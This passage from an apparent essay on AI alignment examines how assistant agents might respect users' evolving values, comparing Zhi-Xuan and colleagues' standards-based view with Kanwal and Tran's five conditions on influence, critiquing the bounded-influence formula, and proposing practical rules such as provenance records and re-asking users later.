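- It respects the values behind her requests, which can take priority over the requests themselves, and lets those values change without manipulating or restricting them.
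- It respects other people, and may refuse to help her harm them.

The manager's agent would do well by these standards. It wouldn't shorten the weekly summary just because she wanted a shorter daily report, though an agent that extrapolated from her choices might. It would tell her that the layout trades detail for speed and let her decide. It would also protect the patients on the list, whose interest in the report no model of her preferences would capture.

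This approach is also closer to current practice than it sounds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful. The model learns an approximation of those standards, although developers usually describe it as learning people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose doing this openly, by training assistants on people's judgements of what good assistance is.

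The main objection is that applying the standards requires an answer to the original question. An assistant should let people's values change in "normatively acceptable" ways, but knowing which ways are acceptable would already solve the problem. The standards also conflict in Alice's case, where respect for the values behind her request favours refusing the fast food and respect for her autonomy favours ordering it. A good human assistant would probably ask her whether she remembered what she had said and then do as she decided. That seems right, but it is a judgement about one case and doesn't follow from the standards.

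Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to give the definitive standards for an assistant, and they say that society will have to settle them collectively. They hope that people with different values can agree more easily on what an assistant may do than on what everyone should want. This is plausible for a clinic's reporting tool but less so for a companion that talks to someone every day for years. People's standards for a good assistant may also shift as they use one.

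### Limits on how a system changes people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, hold that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and that this influence is not bad in itself. They propose limiting how a system changes people, whichever preference it is trying to satisfy. Their model resembles that of Carroll and colleagues but adds two distinctions. It separates a person's beliefs from her preferences, so using a stopwatch to correct the manager's belief about her reading speed doesn't count as changing what she values. It also separates the agent's actions from how its designers have it present options, because either could influence her.

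In the model, the agent tries to improve its estimate of a person's well-being, but only through behaviour that meets five conditions.

*Inner coherence* limits conflict between layers of preference, which range from passing urges through practical goals and a sense of identity to abstract values. The model adds up the disagreement between layers over time, and the total must stay below a fixed tolerance. *Reflective endorsement* requires that a person, looking back with her final preferences, wouldn't much prefer some readily available alternative to what happened. *Epistemic integrity* forbids the system from making her more mistaken, on average, about facts that her preferences depend on. Kanwal and Tran report that, in their earlier research, students changed their preferences about education when they learned that some of their beliefs were inaccurate.

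*Bounded influence* compares how a person's preferences develop with the system and how they would develop under some baseline. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at step *t*, the condition is

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

where B is a budget for influence over the whole period and δ is a limit on any one step.

*Empowerment under uncertainty* is the condition that a system should keep a person's options open, and not commit her to a guess, when it is unsure what she wants. Kanwal and Tran give a formula for each of the other conditions but state this one only in words.

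The conditions are more useful together than separately. Reflective endorsement alone has the same weakness as judging by final preferences, because an assistant could soothe Alice until she endorsed her diet. Bounded influence would limit how far the assistant could change her, and epistemic integrity would stop it from telling her that fast food is harmless. Coherence is more ambiguous because Alice could end her inner conflict either by eating better or by ceasing to care about her health. Kanwal and Tran's example of a parent who works so much to support a family that the family suffers suggests that the practical goal should give way to the deeper commitment.

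Over a long enough period, the formula for bounded influence forbids any lasting influence, however slight. They don't discuss this consequence. Suppose the manager's weight on ease would stay at 2 without the agent, and the agent permanently raises it by 0.5. Each week adds 0.5 to the total, so a budget of 4 runs out after eight weeks. A 2-point jump that lasts two weeks uses up the same budget. The limit δ is meant to control the speed of change, but as written it caps the distance from the baseline, so a slow drift would eventually exceed it too.

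Measurement is the more serious difficulty, because nobody can observe the manager's weights directly. The system would have to infer them from her behaviour, and that inference fails when the system has partly shaped that behaviour. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure conflict, regret and influence, how much of each to tolerate, and what baseline to use. They suggest the baseline should depend on the setting, so a teaching system might have to match a human tutor. The manager's agent could similarly be allowed as much influence as a competent analyst would have had. They also admit that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, because leaving that person alone may not serve them. They describe the conditions as "not uniquely correct" and built no system to test them.

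The five conditions allow a system to do much more than ParetoUD does, but somebody has to choose several numbers. Carroll and colleagues would probably not object, since they expect designers to have to either accept excessive caution or make such judgements. They also note that their model can't directly express a person's preferences about how the system influences her. Alice's first request is such a preference, which suggests asking people for the limits as well as setting them on their behalf. For example, the manager might be happy for an agent to suggest new layouts once a month but not every morning.

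### Rules an agent could follow now

Until somebody can measure influence, agents need simpler rules, and the views above support several.

An agent that must limit its influence should record which ideas came from it, because people remember this poorly. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested how well participants remembered whether they or an AI had produced an idea and its elaboration. When only the idea came from AI, the odds that they correctly identified the source of the elaboration were 65 percent lower than when they had produced both themselves. That would lower a 90 percent chance of being right to about 76 percent. Participants also overestimated their own accuracy. The study is good evidence that people need a record, which few current systems keep, but it didn't test whether having one changes which ideas they decide to keep.

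The agent should ask the manager what she needs before it drafts anything, so that its drafts can't influence her answer. She can then compare her later requests with that answer. The agent shouldn't treat the answer as binding, since her first request was for twelve fields. Asking can also create a preference, as the experiments on pricing and choosing suggest, so it would be safer to ask what the report is for than to ask her to list fields. Hegemann and colleagues' survey about birthday invitations shows that many people can say something useful before they see a design. Researchers don't yet seem to have tested whether an agent that asks first serves people better or influences them less.

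One rule is for the agent to vary what it shows. Leading with different layouts on different days would reveal whether the manager simply takes whatever comes first. It would also help with the problem of the fox, who stopped wanting the grapes he couldn't reach, by making other layouts available. Psychologists have tested the reason for this rule many times, but the rule itself seems to be untested as a safeguard in an agent. It can also overwhelm people, as DiscoverLLM's options did for some who wrote with it.

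**Asking again later** has the most direct support. Simon and colleagues found that students' job preferences had largely shifted back within a week. But asking again can't distinguish a preference that the agent revealed from one that it created and then sustained with a report every morning. To check for that, the agent would have to stop sending the report for a while, with the manager's agreement, before asking.

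These rules address different doubts, and an agent that followed all of them for every decision would be too tiresome to use. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the requirements should grow with a system's influence. An agent that picks the colour of a header row needs none of them. An agent that writes the manager's report every day for years should at least keep the record and ask her again from time to time. If it also decides which patients she hears about, it should occasionally show her what it has left out.
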